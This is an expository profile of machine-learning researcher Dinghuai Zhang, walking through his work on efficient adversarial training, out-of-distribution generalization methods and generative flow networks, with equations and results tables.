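# Dinghuai Zhang: research career from Peking University to Mila and Microsoft Research

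## Zhang's career from Peking University to Microsoft Research

Dinghuai Zhang (张鼎怀) is a machine-learning researcher. They studied mathematics at Peking University, moved to Montreal for a PhD at Mila, the AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and were working at Microsoft Research by September 2025. The applications they studied changed from image classifiers to molecules to language models, but most of their papers address one of three problems.

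Zhang's earliest papers deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign, which any driver would ignore, can make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. The usual defense is adversarial training, which means creating such examples during training and teaching the model to get them right.

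Models also fail when nobody is attacking them, if the data they encounter differ from the training set. Suppose nearly every cow in a photo collection stands on grass. A model trained on those photos can score well by recognizing grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability to perform well on data that differ systematically from the training data, as the beach photo does.

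Most of Zhang's PhD work is about getting a model to produce varied good answers instead of only the best one. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores each finished output, and the usual goal is to maximize that number. A model trained this way can drift toward repeating one high-scoring answer, such as suggesting the same top-rated dish seven times when someone asks for a week of dinner ideas. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Zhang's main tool against it is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. A dish with half the score of another would then be suggested half as often.

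### Peking University

On a homepage from about early 2024, Zhang writes of being an undergraduate in the School of Mathematical Sciences at Peking University and working there with Zhanxing Zhu and Bin Dong. The homepage gives no years, so rough dates have to be inferred from the publications. The earliest entry in *Dinghuai Zhang*, a publication list on the computer-science bibliography dblp (last updated 13 December 2025), is a May 2019 preprint on YOPO, a method of adversarial training that needs less computation. Zhu and Dong are co-authors, and Zhang shares equal credit with Tianyuan Zhang and Yiping Lu.

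Two more robustness papers with Zhu followed in 2020. One was about certification, or proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. In the other, Zhang and colleagues tried to make image classifiers rely on an object's shape. The collaboration with Zhu overlaps with the next stage of Zhang's career, since both Zhu and Aaron Courville, a professor in Montreal, are co-authors of an October 2020 preprint on statistical inference. In dblp, it is Zhang's last paper with Zhu and first with Courville.

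### The PhD in Montreal and two internships

According to Zhang's homepage, Zhang was a PhD student at the University of Montreal and Mila, in both Bengio's group and Courville's (listed under the nickname "Aaron's Army"). Zhang published with Courville first, in 2021, on out-of-distribution generalization, including a paper on whether a smaller network within a trained one might perform better on changed data. Zhang's first joint preprint with Bengio, in June 2021, was on the same subject, and their first on GFlowNets followed in February 2022.

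After that, most of the listed papers are about GFlowNets, but Zhang continued to work on robustness. Zhang was first author of a June 2022 paper on robust ensembles, which are groups of models that vote, and a co-author of a 2023 paper on robustness to several kinds of attack at once.

During the PhD, Zhang also spent time at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2022) note on the first page of *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* that Zhang did the work during an internship at Meta AI. Three of the six authors, Qinqing Zheng, Amy Zhang and Ricky T. Q. Chen, were affiliated with FAIR. The paper is about reinforcement learning and doesn't use GFlowNets, but it addresses the same problem of how to keep several good options available.

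Its starting point is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Over time the agent maximizes the sum of

$$r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t)),$$

with later steps counting for somewhat less. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the agent's policy $\pi$ (how random its choice of action is in situation $x_t$), and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In principle the bonus should lead the agent to try quite different courses of action. In practice, the popular algorithm Soft Actor-Critic usually draws each action from a single bell curve, so the agent only jitters around one choice. At a fork in the road it would wobble down the left branch and might never try the right one.

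Zhang and colleagues add a step in which the agent draws a hidden state at random, then draws its action from a bell curve that depends on that state. Across all the hidden states, the actions follow a mixture of infinitely many bell curves, which they prove can approximate any continuous distribution. So both branches of the fork can be likely while the ditch between them stays unlikely.

The trouble is computing the bonus, since the entropy of the mixture has no simple formula. An obvious estimate, borrowed from standard methods of approximate inference, works out as

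$$\text{estimate} = \text{true entropy} + \text{error},$$

where the error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and it has no ceiling. An agent that tries to raise the estimate can therefore succeed by making the error larger, without acting any more variedly. This is what happened in a preliminary experiment: the estimate climbed to the order of $10^{18}$ and the agents did not learn.

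For each action, the replacement estimate draws $K+1$ hidden states, including the one that produced the action, and averages the action's probability over all of them. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true entropy, and it approaches the true value as $K$ grows, so the agent can no longer gain from an unbounded overestimate. Drawing extra hidden states adds little computing time because a computer can handle them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues called the full algorithm Stochastic Marginal Actor-Critic. On continuous control tasks, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint, it learned from less experience than competing methods of the same family.

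Zhang also interned with Apple's machine learning research group. The internship led to *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), posted in June of that year. The paper applies GFlowNets to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps. Such a model learns to imitate its training images, so getting more attractive images, or images that fit the written request better, requires adjusting it afterwards with a reward. Earlier methods trained the model to maximize that reward. Zhang and colleagues instead treated each denoising step as one step in building an object, and trained the model to make high-reward images relatively likely rather than to produce only the best one. On Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, their method made better use of the same number of generated samples than the reinforcement-learning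 baseline did.

Zhang's connection with Apple continued after that paper. Five of the six co-authors worked with Zhang again on an October 2024 preprint about another design for text-to-image models.

### Microsoft Research

Zhang moved to Microsoft sometime between early 2024, when Zhang's homepage still described a PhD student, and September 2025, when *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) listed Microsoft Research as Zhang's affiliation. That paper applies the GFlowNet idea to language models that reason. The latest dated evidence for the post is the program of *Structured Probabilistic Inference & Generative Modeling* (2025), a workshop held on 6 December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It lists Zhang as an organizer from Microsoft Research.

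Neither document gives Zhang's job title, group or office, and co-authors' locations are only weak evidence of where Zhang works. Jianfeng Gao and Xiaodong Liu, two of Zhang's co-authors on *FlowRL*, share the Microsoft Research affiliation. But Zhang's own list, *Publications*, also has a 2025 paper with Carles Domingo-Enrich, who is listed in the workshop program at Microsoft Research New England.

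The end of the PhD is also unclear. Zhang's homepage lists no thesis, and Mila's page on Zhang lists publications up to April 2026 but no role, supervisor or dates of study. The latest evidence for the Microsoft post is the December 2025 workshop program, so it is not known whether Zhang still holds it.

### Collaborators

dblp lists about 45 works by Zhang up to December 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. The table shows how many of these Zhang wrote with each main collaborator, and the span of years in which those works first appeared in dblp.

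| Collaborator | Joint works | First appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 24 | 2021–2025 |
| Aaron Courville | 11 | 2020–2023 |
| Nikolay Malkin | 9 | 2022–2023 |
| Ling Pan | 7 | 2022–2025 |
| Ricky T. Q. Chen | 4 | 2022–2023 |
| Zhanxing Zhu | 4 | 2019–2020 |
| Zhen Liu | 3 | 2022–2025 |
| Bin Dong | 1 | 2019 |

Bengio co-authored more than half the works, including all nine with Malkin and all four with Chen. The papers with Malkin and Pan are mostly about GFlowNets themselves, covering their theory, how to train them faster, and how to handle random environments. Chen worked with Zhang on the FAIR internship project and on GFlowNets.

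Zhen Liu has written only a few papers with Zhang, but over a longer period. Liu co-wrote the first GFlowNet paper in 2022, and from late 2024 the two worked on using a reward to adjust image and 3D generators while preserving variety. *Publications* lists a fourth joint paper, from NeurIPS 2025, that dblp had not yet recorded.

Zhang is first author on twelve of the works listed in dblp, published from 2019 to 2024. From June 2024 they also appear as last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in machine-learning papers.

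### Workshops and safety

Zhang has helped run two kinds of workshop. The longer-running one covers structured probabilistic inference and generative modeling. Probabilistic inference means working out complicated probability distributions or drawing samples from them, and generative modeling means learning the distribution behind a set of data. GFlowNets belong to both areas. Zhang is listed first among the seven organizers of both editions held at ICML, another leading conference, and Bengio also helped organize both.

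In the 2023 edition of *Structured Probabilistic Inference and Generative Modeling*, Zhang, Du and colleagues said that existing methods struggle with highly structured data and invited researchers from the natural sciences as well as machine learning. For the 2024 edition, Zhang, Du and colleagues kept most of that text and added optimal control and decision making to the applications.

By its December 2025 NeurIPS edition, the workshop had nine organizers, including Zhang. Four of the others (Jiajun He, Yuanqi Du, Francisco Vargas and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato) had written a paper with him that February on neural samplers, networks that learn to draw from a given distribution. The organizers had turned the workshop toward large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, and held a panel on whether probabilistic inference was still relevant to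 these models. The workshop's topics included alignment and adjusting models with a reward, as two technical applications among many.

The other workshop, Safe Generative AI, was entirely about safety and took place at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI Workshop* (2024) begins by noting that many AI researchers think advanced AI could endanger human society, especially if it becomes smarter than people. It then lists key concerns that are more down to earth: harmful or biased content, adversarial attacks, privacy and security, unfairness in what models generate, the ethics of deploying them, weak robustness on out-of-distribution data, and overconfidence in the reliability of what models produce. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) repeats these seven and adds the reliability of generative models, safe exploration (in scientific discovery, for example)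 and evaluation.

Zhang's early papers on adversarial attacks and out-of-distribution data overlap with the workshop's agenda, but the opening statement does not necessarily represent Zhang's personal view. It was issued on behalf of eight organizers, including Bengio and Ling Pan, and describes what "many AI researchers" believe without quite saying that the organizers agree. *Safe Generative AI*, the abstract by Liu, Pan and colleagues on the conference's own site, describes the same event but omits the sentence about smarter-than-human systems and mentions only "significant safety concerns."

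Zhang's only public personal statement about AI safety appears to be one line on their homepage. After listing scientific discovery, probabilistic methods, and exploration as research interests, Zhang adds that they have "also conducted AI safety research (distribution shift, causal representation learning)". Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data, such as a photo of a cow on a beach when the training photos showed cows in pastures. Causal representation learning tries to make a model describe its data in terms of cause and effect, in the hope that causes will hold up in new settings where spurious correlations fail. The out-of-distribution papers of 2021 fit this description well. The parenthesis doesn't include GFlowNets or Zhang's work on adversarial examples, which many researchers would also count as safety research.

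## Robustness research at Peking University and in the first years at Mila

When Zhang began publishing, adversarial training was one of the most effective defenses against adversarial examples, but it could require dozens of times more computation than ordinary training. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a NeurIPS paper, introduced YOPO, a method intended to reduce that computation. In Montreal, Zhang worked on two ways to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, which can make them fail even without an attacker.

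### YOPO

Adversarial training is a contest over the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The attacker pushes the loss up and training pushes it back down:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} \; \ell(\theta;\, x+\eta,\, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\eta$ for the attacker's change to the image. No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

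The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), approaches the worst alteration in small steps because no formula gives it directly. Each step takes a full pass forward through the network to compute the loss and a full pass backward to find which way to nudge each pixel. With 40 such steps per image, training takes about 40 times as much computation as usual.

Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut by treating the network as a process that unfolds over time, with each layer as one time step:

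$$x_1 = f_0(x_0+\eta,\,\theta_0), \qquad x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t,\,\theta_t).$$

Choosing weights that steer the final state toward the right answer is then a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The attacker makes it a two-player game. A standard result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, breaks the problem into a separate condition for each time step, here a layer. Each condition involves only its layer and a vector $p$ that measures how sensitive the final loss is to the layer's output.

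The alteration $\eta$ appears in the first equation and nowhere else. The condition for the best attack therefore contains only the first layer and its $p$. Ordinary calculus gives the same result:

$$\nabla_\eta\, \ell = p \cdot \nabla_\eta f_0(x_0+\eta,\,\theta_0).$$

The later layers matter only through $p$. Computing $p$ takes a full pass through the network, while the other factor needs only the first layer and takes little compute.

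YOPO computes $p$ once, holds it fixed for several quick updates of the image, and then computes it again. Since $p$ depends on the altered image, it goes slightly out of date as the image changes, but a few updates do little harm.

According to the paper, ten-step PGD makes ten full forward and backward passes for each weight update and changes the image ten times. YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes, each followed by three image updates that need little compute, so it changes the image 15 times with half as many full passes. It also trains on all five intermediate versions of the image, whereas PGD trains only on the last.

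The main test used a large network called Wide ResNet34 and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. The attack in the third column is 20-step PGD on the trained model.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
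| Free-8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matched ten-step PGD in less than a fifth of the time. YOPO-3-5 lost about four points of accuracy under attack but took only 28% longer than ordinary training. The attack still fooled even the best model on more than half the images.

Fewer passes through the network explain only part of the time saved. Five-step PGD needs about as much computation as YOPO-5-3 for each sweep through the training data, but it took more than three times as long overall. YOPO presumably also needs fewer sweeps, because it trains on more versions of each image.

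YOPO also sped up training with TRADES, a different objective for robust models. On a smaller network, it cut training time from 633 minutes to 259 and raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 46.1%.

Free-8 is a version of a method that another group developed at the same time. Zhang and colleagues describe that method as essentially YOPO with a single image update per full pass, apart from the timing of the weight updates. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in *Fast Is Better than Free* that training with a single attack step from a random starting point could make models about as robust as training with many-step PGD, and took only minutes on CIFAR-10. But single-step training can collapse suddenly, leaving a model that resists only weak attacks like the one it was trained on.

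### Smaller robustness papers

Zhang also worked on robustness guarantees, ensembles and the features a model uses. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives a guarantee by solving an optimization problem for the lowest average score that any permitted attack could cause, given the score on the unaltered input. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) presents a way to build ensembles that outperformed earlier boosting methods and larger single models in experiments. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) filters out texture during training so that the model learns to recognize shape, then trains it briefly on unfiltered images so that it can work without the filter.

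### Risk extrapolation

Texture is only one possible source of spurious correlations. Zhang's first papers from Montreal on out-of-distribution generalization, which Zhang counts as safety research, address the problem more generally. Their methods assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different farms for the cow photos. Ordinary training pools the data and so loses information about which correlations vary between environments. If cows stand on grass in 90% of one farm's photos and 80% of another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

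*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (REx) uses this clue. David Krueger led the work, which appeared at ICML in 2021, and Caballero, Zhang and Courville are among his seven co-authors. They assume that whatever varies between training environments will also vary in later use, perhaps by much more. A model should therefore have about the same risk, or average loss, in every training environment.

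The standard test Colored MNIST shows how this works. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related method, describes the task as telling handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from digits from 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on shape can get only 75% right. Each digit is also red or green. Color matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test.

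| What the model uses | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Sum | Variance | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training favors color because its total error is lower, and the resulting model then fails the test badly. REx adds a penalty for uneven risks. In the notation of *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), it minimizes

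$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big),$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With error rates standing in for risks, color scores $0.30 + 0.0025\lambda$ and shape scores $0.50$. Shape wins once $\lambda$ is above 80.

The word "extrapolation" comes from an earlier form of the method. A common way to prepare for change is to minimize the risk in the worst training environment, or equivalently in the worst mixture of them. Here that would select color, whose worst error is 0.20, over shape, whose worst error is 0.25. REx also allows negative weights in the mixture, as long as all the weights add up to one. With weights of 2 and −1, color's error becomes $2 \times 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.30$, the same as in a hypothetical environment where color agreed with the label 70% of the time. Shape's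 error stays at 0.25, which is now the lower of the two. In practice, Krueger and colleagues use the variance penalty because it makes the optimization smoother.

### A better network inside the biased one

In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) asked whether the structure of the network matters, whereas REx changes what the model learns from. They claim that even a network that relies on a spurious correlation contains a subnetwork that doesn't, and that this subnetwork can do better on changed data than the full network.

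The idea comes from a simple linear case in which one feature reliably gives the right answer and many others usually agree with it. A trained classifier spreads its weight over all of them, so when the others become misleading, their combined effect can outweigh the reliable one. A classifier that drops the right connections does about as well on data like the training set and better on changed data.

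In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which connections those are. Zhang and colleagues search for them with a mask $m$, which has a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to drop. Their method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), has three steps:

1. Train the full network in the usual way.
2. Freeze its weights $W$ and learn the mask, by minimizing the loss of the masked network $m \odot W$ plus a penalty that favors dropping weights.
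3. Return the surviving weights to the values they had before any training, and train the subnetwork alone.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off, so in step 2 MRM learns a probability of keeping each weight and draws masks from those probabilities, using a smooth approximation of the switch. Step 3 uses an idea from the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the finding that a large network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own from their initial values.

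Zhang and colleagues used FullColoredMNIST, a ten-class set of digits on colored backgrounds, to test whether such subnetworks exist. They trained an ordinary network on biased data, then searched it for a mask using data with the same distribution as the test data. They found a subnetwork that recognized digits, and its structure didn't depend on which spurious color pattern the network had learned.

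This is good evidence that the biased network still held information about shape, but weaker evidence that it already contained a working digit recognizer, because choosing which of many thousands of weights to keep is itself a powerful form of learning. The search also used data resembling the test data, which a real user would not have. Zhang and colleagues call this version an "oracle". MRM itself has to find its mask using only the training data.

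Without such help, MRM's performance depends heavily on the dataset. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested it on three datasets in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*: FullColoredMNIST, everyday objects on plain colored backgrounds, and everyday objects in real scenes. In the first two, 80% of the images in one training environment and 60% in the other paired each class with its own background. In the third, the shares were 90% and 70%. The test images had no such pairing.

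The table gives test accuracy first without and then with the subnetwork search. IRM (invariant risk minimization) aims to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and GroupDRO minimizes the risk in the worst environment.

| Training method | Digits on colors | Objects on colors | Objects in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% → 81.0% | 59.2% → 60.7% | 27.4% → 26.7% |
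| IRM | 78.0% → 89.3% | 62.9% → 64.5% | 36.9% → 36.9% |
| REx | 87.8% → 92.2% | 64.7% → 64.5% | 36.7% → 36.7% |
| GroupDRO | 62.9% → 80.5% | 66.8% → 66.2% | 31.3% → 29.4% |
| Ordinary, on unbiased data | 94.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |

On digits, the search helped every method, and combined with REx it came within two points of a model trained on unbiased data. On objects, it changed little and slightly lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons. Wang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, which did somewhat better in every row, so they had no reason to tune MRM generously. But the gap between the digit and object results is too large for that alone to explain.

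Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*. They analyze a linear classifier with one reliable feature and many spurious ones, each of which agrees with the label with probability $p$. Their upper bound on the training error falls as the following quantity rises:

$$\pi_{\text{inv}} + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i\, \pi_i.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{inv}}$ is the probability of keeping the reliable feature's weight, $\pi_i$ is the same probability for spurious feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the size of that feature's weight relative to the reliable one. The bound on test error improves only as $\pi_{\text{inv}}$ increases. So if $p$ is 0.9, keeping the spurious weights can help a search lower training error, and that benefit disappears only when $p$ falls to 0.5 and the spurious features predict the label no better than chance.

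The search for a mask needs enough counterexamples, such as cows on beaches. Park and colleagues find some by training a deliberately biased model and collecting the images it gets wrong. They then give those images more weight in the search. With only 0.5% counterexamples in the training data, their method reached 93.4% on a colored-digit test, compared with 86.7% for the next best method.

MRM fails when the training data contains no counterexamples. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a test on images of two digits, one above the other. In training, the top digit always predicted the label as well as the bottom one did, and the network learned to ignore the bottom digit because the top one was easier to read. When the top digit was no longer informative, the subnetworks that MRM found did no better than chance. The original claim that a biased network contains an unbiased subnetwork therefore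 holds only if something in training led the network to learn the right feature.

### The DomainBed objection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) raised a more general challenge in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They argued that papers in this field were hard to compare because each used its own datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. They built a benchmark, DomainBed, and used it to test nine existing algorithms in the same way on seven datasets. Ordinary training, carefully done, matched or beat the specialized methods. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, ordinary training had a better average than published results, even when they picked the strongest competitor for each dataset.

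Much of the dispute is about how to choose settings such as $\lambda$. The usual way is to hold back some training data and keep the version of the model that does best on it. On Colored MNIST this would defeat the purpose of REx by favoring a model that uses color, which gets 85% right on average on data like the training set, over one that uses shape, which gets 75%. Choosing by accuracy on the test environment would avoid this, but data from that environment isn't available in advance in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm that doesn't specify how to choose its settings as incomplete. The methods are sensitive to other choices too. Zhang and colleagues remark in their slides that penalties of this kind work well only if they start at around 100 training steps.

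Krueger and colleagues cite the benchmark in their paper on REx, and the assumption behind their method suggests a partial answer. REx should help when the strength of the spurious correlation differs between training environments, because only then do uneven risks reveal it. The results from Wang and colleagues fit this. In environments built to differ in that way, accuracy rose from 62.2% with ordinary training to 87.8% with REx on digits, and from 27.4% to 36.7% on objects in scenes. Some of DomainBed's environments differ in other respects. In Rotated MNIST, each environment is a different angle of rotation, and there is no obvious reason why equal risks across angles should reveal a shortcut. This supports using REx for a particular kind of shift, but not as a general replacement for ordinary training, and a user often won't know which kind of shift to expect.

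Later work on the subnetwork idea tried to reduce the need for outside information. In *SFP*, the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues object that most such methods rely on data from outside the training distribution. Their method looks for training images with unusually low loss, on the theory that the shortcut works on these images, and penalizes the features the model uses for them.

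By 2025, improved ordinary training was still hard to beat. *ERM++* (2025) reports that better-tuned ordinary training exceeded the previous best accuracy by more than four percentage points on the sketch and clip-art portions of DomainNet, a large collection of images in different styles. Adding MIRO, a specialized method, to this training improved results substantially on two other datasets but made little difference on the rest.

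## Generative flow networks, the main subject of the PhD

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets about eight months before Zhang's first paper on them came out in February 2022. Its main application was drug research, where a laboratory can test many candidate molecules at once but chooses them using a score that only roughly predicts the test results. Testing a batch of near-copies of the top-scoring molecule is risky, because if the score is wrong about one of them, it is probably wrong about them all.

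Bengio and colleagues compared the building process to water running through pipes. Water enters at the empty starting point, each junction is a partly built object, and each outlet is a finished one. If the flow out of each outlet equals that object's reward $R(x)$, and no junction gains or loses water, then the flow at the entrance equals the sum of all the rewards, the partition function $Z$. If a drop at each junction takes each outgoing pipe with probability proportional to the flow through it, the drop comes out at object $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$.

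### A two-object example

If there are two possible objects, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 3, then $Z = 4$, and a GFlowNet should produce A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. A model that maximizes reward would always produce B, for an average reward of 3. The GFlowNet would produce more varied objects, but its average reward would be 2.5.

With two objects, $Z$ is easy to compute. With molecules there are far too many rewards to add up. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, therefore treat $Z$ as one more number for the model to learn. If each object has only one building sequence $\tau$, their loss is

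$$L(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z\, P_F(\tau)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the model follows that sequence. With $Z = 4$, a wrong policy and the right one give these losses:

| Policy | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally likely | $(\log \frac{4 \times 1/2}{1})^2 = (\log 2)^2 \approx 0.48$ | $(\log \frac{4 \times 1/2}{3})^2 = (\log \frac{2}{3})^2 \approx 0.16$ |
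| A 1/4, B 3/4 | $(\log 1)^2 = 0$ | $(\log 1)^2 = 0$ |

Before squaring, the logarithm is positive for A, which the wrong policy produces too often, and negative for B, which it produces too rarely. Changing $Z$ can't make both losses zero, because with equal odds A's loss is zero only at $Z = 2$ and B's only at $Z = 6$.

Most objects have more than one building sequence. Say A consists of three parts that can go on in any order, which makes six sequences, while B has only one. Bengio and colleagues prove that a method which treats each sequence as a separate outcome will produce A too often, here with probability $6/(6+3) = 2/3$ instead of $1/4$. For large molecules the error can grow exponentially. The full trajectory balance loss prevents it with a second policy, $P_B$, which gives the probabilities of the different ways to take a finished object apart:

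$$L(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z\, P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\, P_B(\tau \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

$P_B$ divides an object's reward among the sequences that build it. If it divides A's reward equally among its six sequences, each gets a sixth, and A's total probability returns to $1/4$.

### How new is it?

The entropy bonus that Zhang worked with at FAIR already gave reinforcement learning a way to keep several options open. When every object has only one building sequence, a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus, as Whitammer and colleagues note. The original argument for GFlowNets was that the standard bonus fails when objects have several sequences. But *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) credits later work with showing that GFlowNets fit into entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. One way to do this is to fix $P_B$ and add $\log P_B$ to the agent's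 reward at each step, which removes the overcounting.

The other close relative is variational inference, which approximates a difficult probability distribution by adjusting a simpler model until the two are close. Zhang is a co-author of the main comparison. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, prove that if a GFlowNet trains only on sequences it generates itself, then on average

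$$\nabla_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_F \,\|\, P_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_F}\big[\nabla_\theta L(\tau)\big].$$

The left side is the gradient that a standard variational method follows to bring the model's distribution over sequences closer to the target, written here as $P_B$. The right side is half the trajectory balance gradient. In the two-object example with equal odds, both sides equal $\log 3$ when $\theta$ is the probability of A.

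The methods differ when the training sequences come from another source, such as a policy that explores more or a set of known good examples. Variational inference then usually has to reweight the sequences, which can make training very noisy. Trajectory balance needs no reweighting because the right policy has zero loss on every sequence. Whitammer and colleagues found this useful when the target has many separate peaks. Tristan Deleu's *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) also treats the connection as "more than superficial" and shows how to convert each kind of model into the other. GFlowNets are therefore better understood as a flexible way to train a familiar kind of model than as a separate branch of machine learning.

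### Learning the reward from data

Zhang's first paper on the subject uses that flexibility. Often no reward is available, only a collection of examples, such as images of handwritten digits. *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang, Malkin and colleagues, ICML 2022) introduces EB-GFN, or energy-based GFlowNet, a method that learns the reward and the sampler together.

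A neural network assigns an energy $\mathcal{E}(x)$ to each possible image $x$. Low energy means that the image is plausible, and the reward is $R(x) = e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$. Training has to lower the energy of real images, but doing only that could result in low energy for every image. Training therefore also has to raise the energy of implausible images to which the network assigns low energy, and finding them requires sampling from the network's own distribution.

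The usual tool for this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one image and makes many small random changes, but it can easily get stuck. To get from a 3 to a 7, for example, it would have to pass through images that look like neither digit, and it rarely accepts such steps.

EB-GFN uses a GFlowNet instead. The images are black and white, and every pixel starts out unspecified. At each step the GFlowNet picks one pixel and paints it black or white, while the backward policy $P_B$ erases one pixel at a time. A round of training goes as follows:

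1. With probability $\alpha$, have the GFlowNet paint an image from scratch. Otherwise take a training image and erase it pixel by pixel, which gives a painting sequence in reverse.
2. Compute the image's reward from the current energy, and update the GFlowNet with the trajectory balance loss.
3. Take a training image $x$, erase $K$ of its pixels, and have the GFlowNet repaint them. Call the result $x'$.
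4. Accept or reject $x'$ with a standard MCMC rule that corrects for errors in the GFlowNet. After a rejection, set $x' = x$.
5. Update the energy network to reduce $\mathcal{E}(x) - \mathcal{E}(x')$. This makes the real image more plausible and the repainted one less so.

A small $K$ changes only a few pixels, while the largest possible $K$ produces an entirely new image. Some experiments used the largest value throughout, and others raised $K$ gradually from 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that step 4 would accept every proposal from a perfectly trained GFlowNet. Without a learned sampler, the same result would require comparing all $2^K$ ways to repaint the pixels, more than a million for $K = 20$. Once the GFlowNet's images follow the same distribution as the training images, the two terms in step 5 cancel on average and the energy settles.

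The first experiment used an Ising model, a grid of particles that each point up or down. Neighboring particles tend to point the same way or opposite ways, depending on the sign of their interaction. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from a model with known interaction strengths and used each method to estimate the strength for every pair of particles. For a 10 × 10 grid with weak interactions, EB-GFN scored 6.1 on a logarithmic accuracy scale and two MCMC methods scored 4.8. If the logarithms are natural, EB-GFN's error was about a quarter of theirs. Its advantage disappeared when the interactions were stronger.

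The second experiment used seven patterns of points on a plane, such as spirals and a checkerboard, with each point encoded as 32 bits. Models were compared on negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to unseen data. EB-GFN had the best result on six of the seven patterns, but most margins were tiny. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) reports a re-run that came within 0.02 of the original figures on every pattern, but a shift of that size is enough to put EB-GFN slightly behind its strongest competitor, ALOE+, on two of them. The checkerboard result is more convincing, with 20.70 for EB-GFN against 21.14 for ALOE+, which had a sampler about 30 times larger.

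On small binary images, EB-GFN beat the strongest MCMC method, Gibbs-With-Gradients, on three datasets out of four. Lower is again better.

| Dataset | EB-GFN | Gibbs-With-Gradients | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 112.6 | 115.0 | 133.9 |
| Silhouettes | 185.6 | 188.8 | 475.6 |
| Static MNIST (digits) | 102.4 | 99.4 | 173.6 |
| Dynamic MNIST (digits) | 105.8 | 108.3 | 162.3 |

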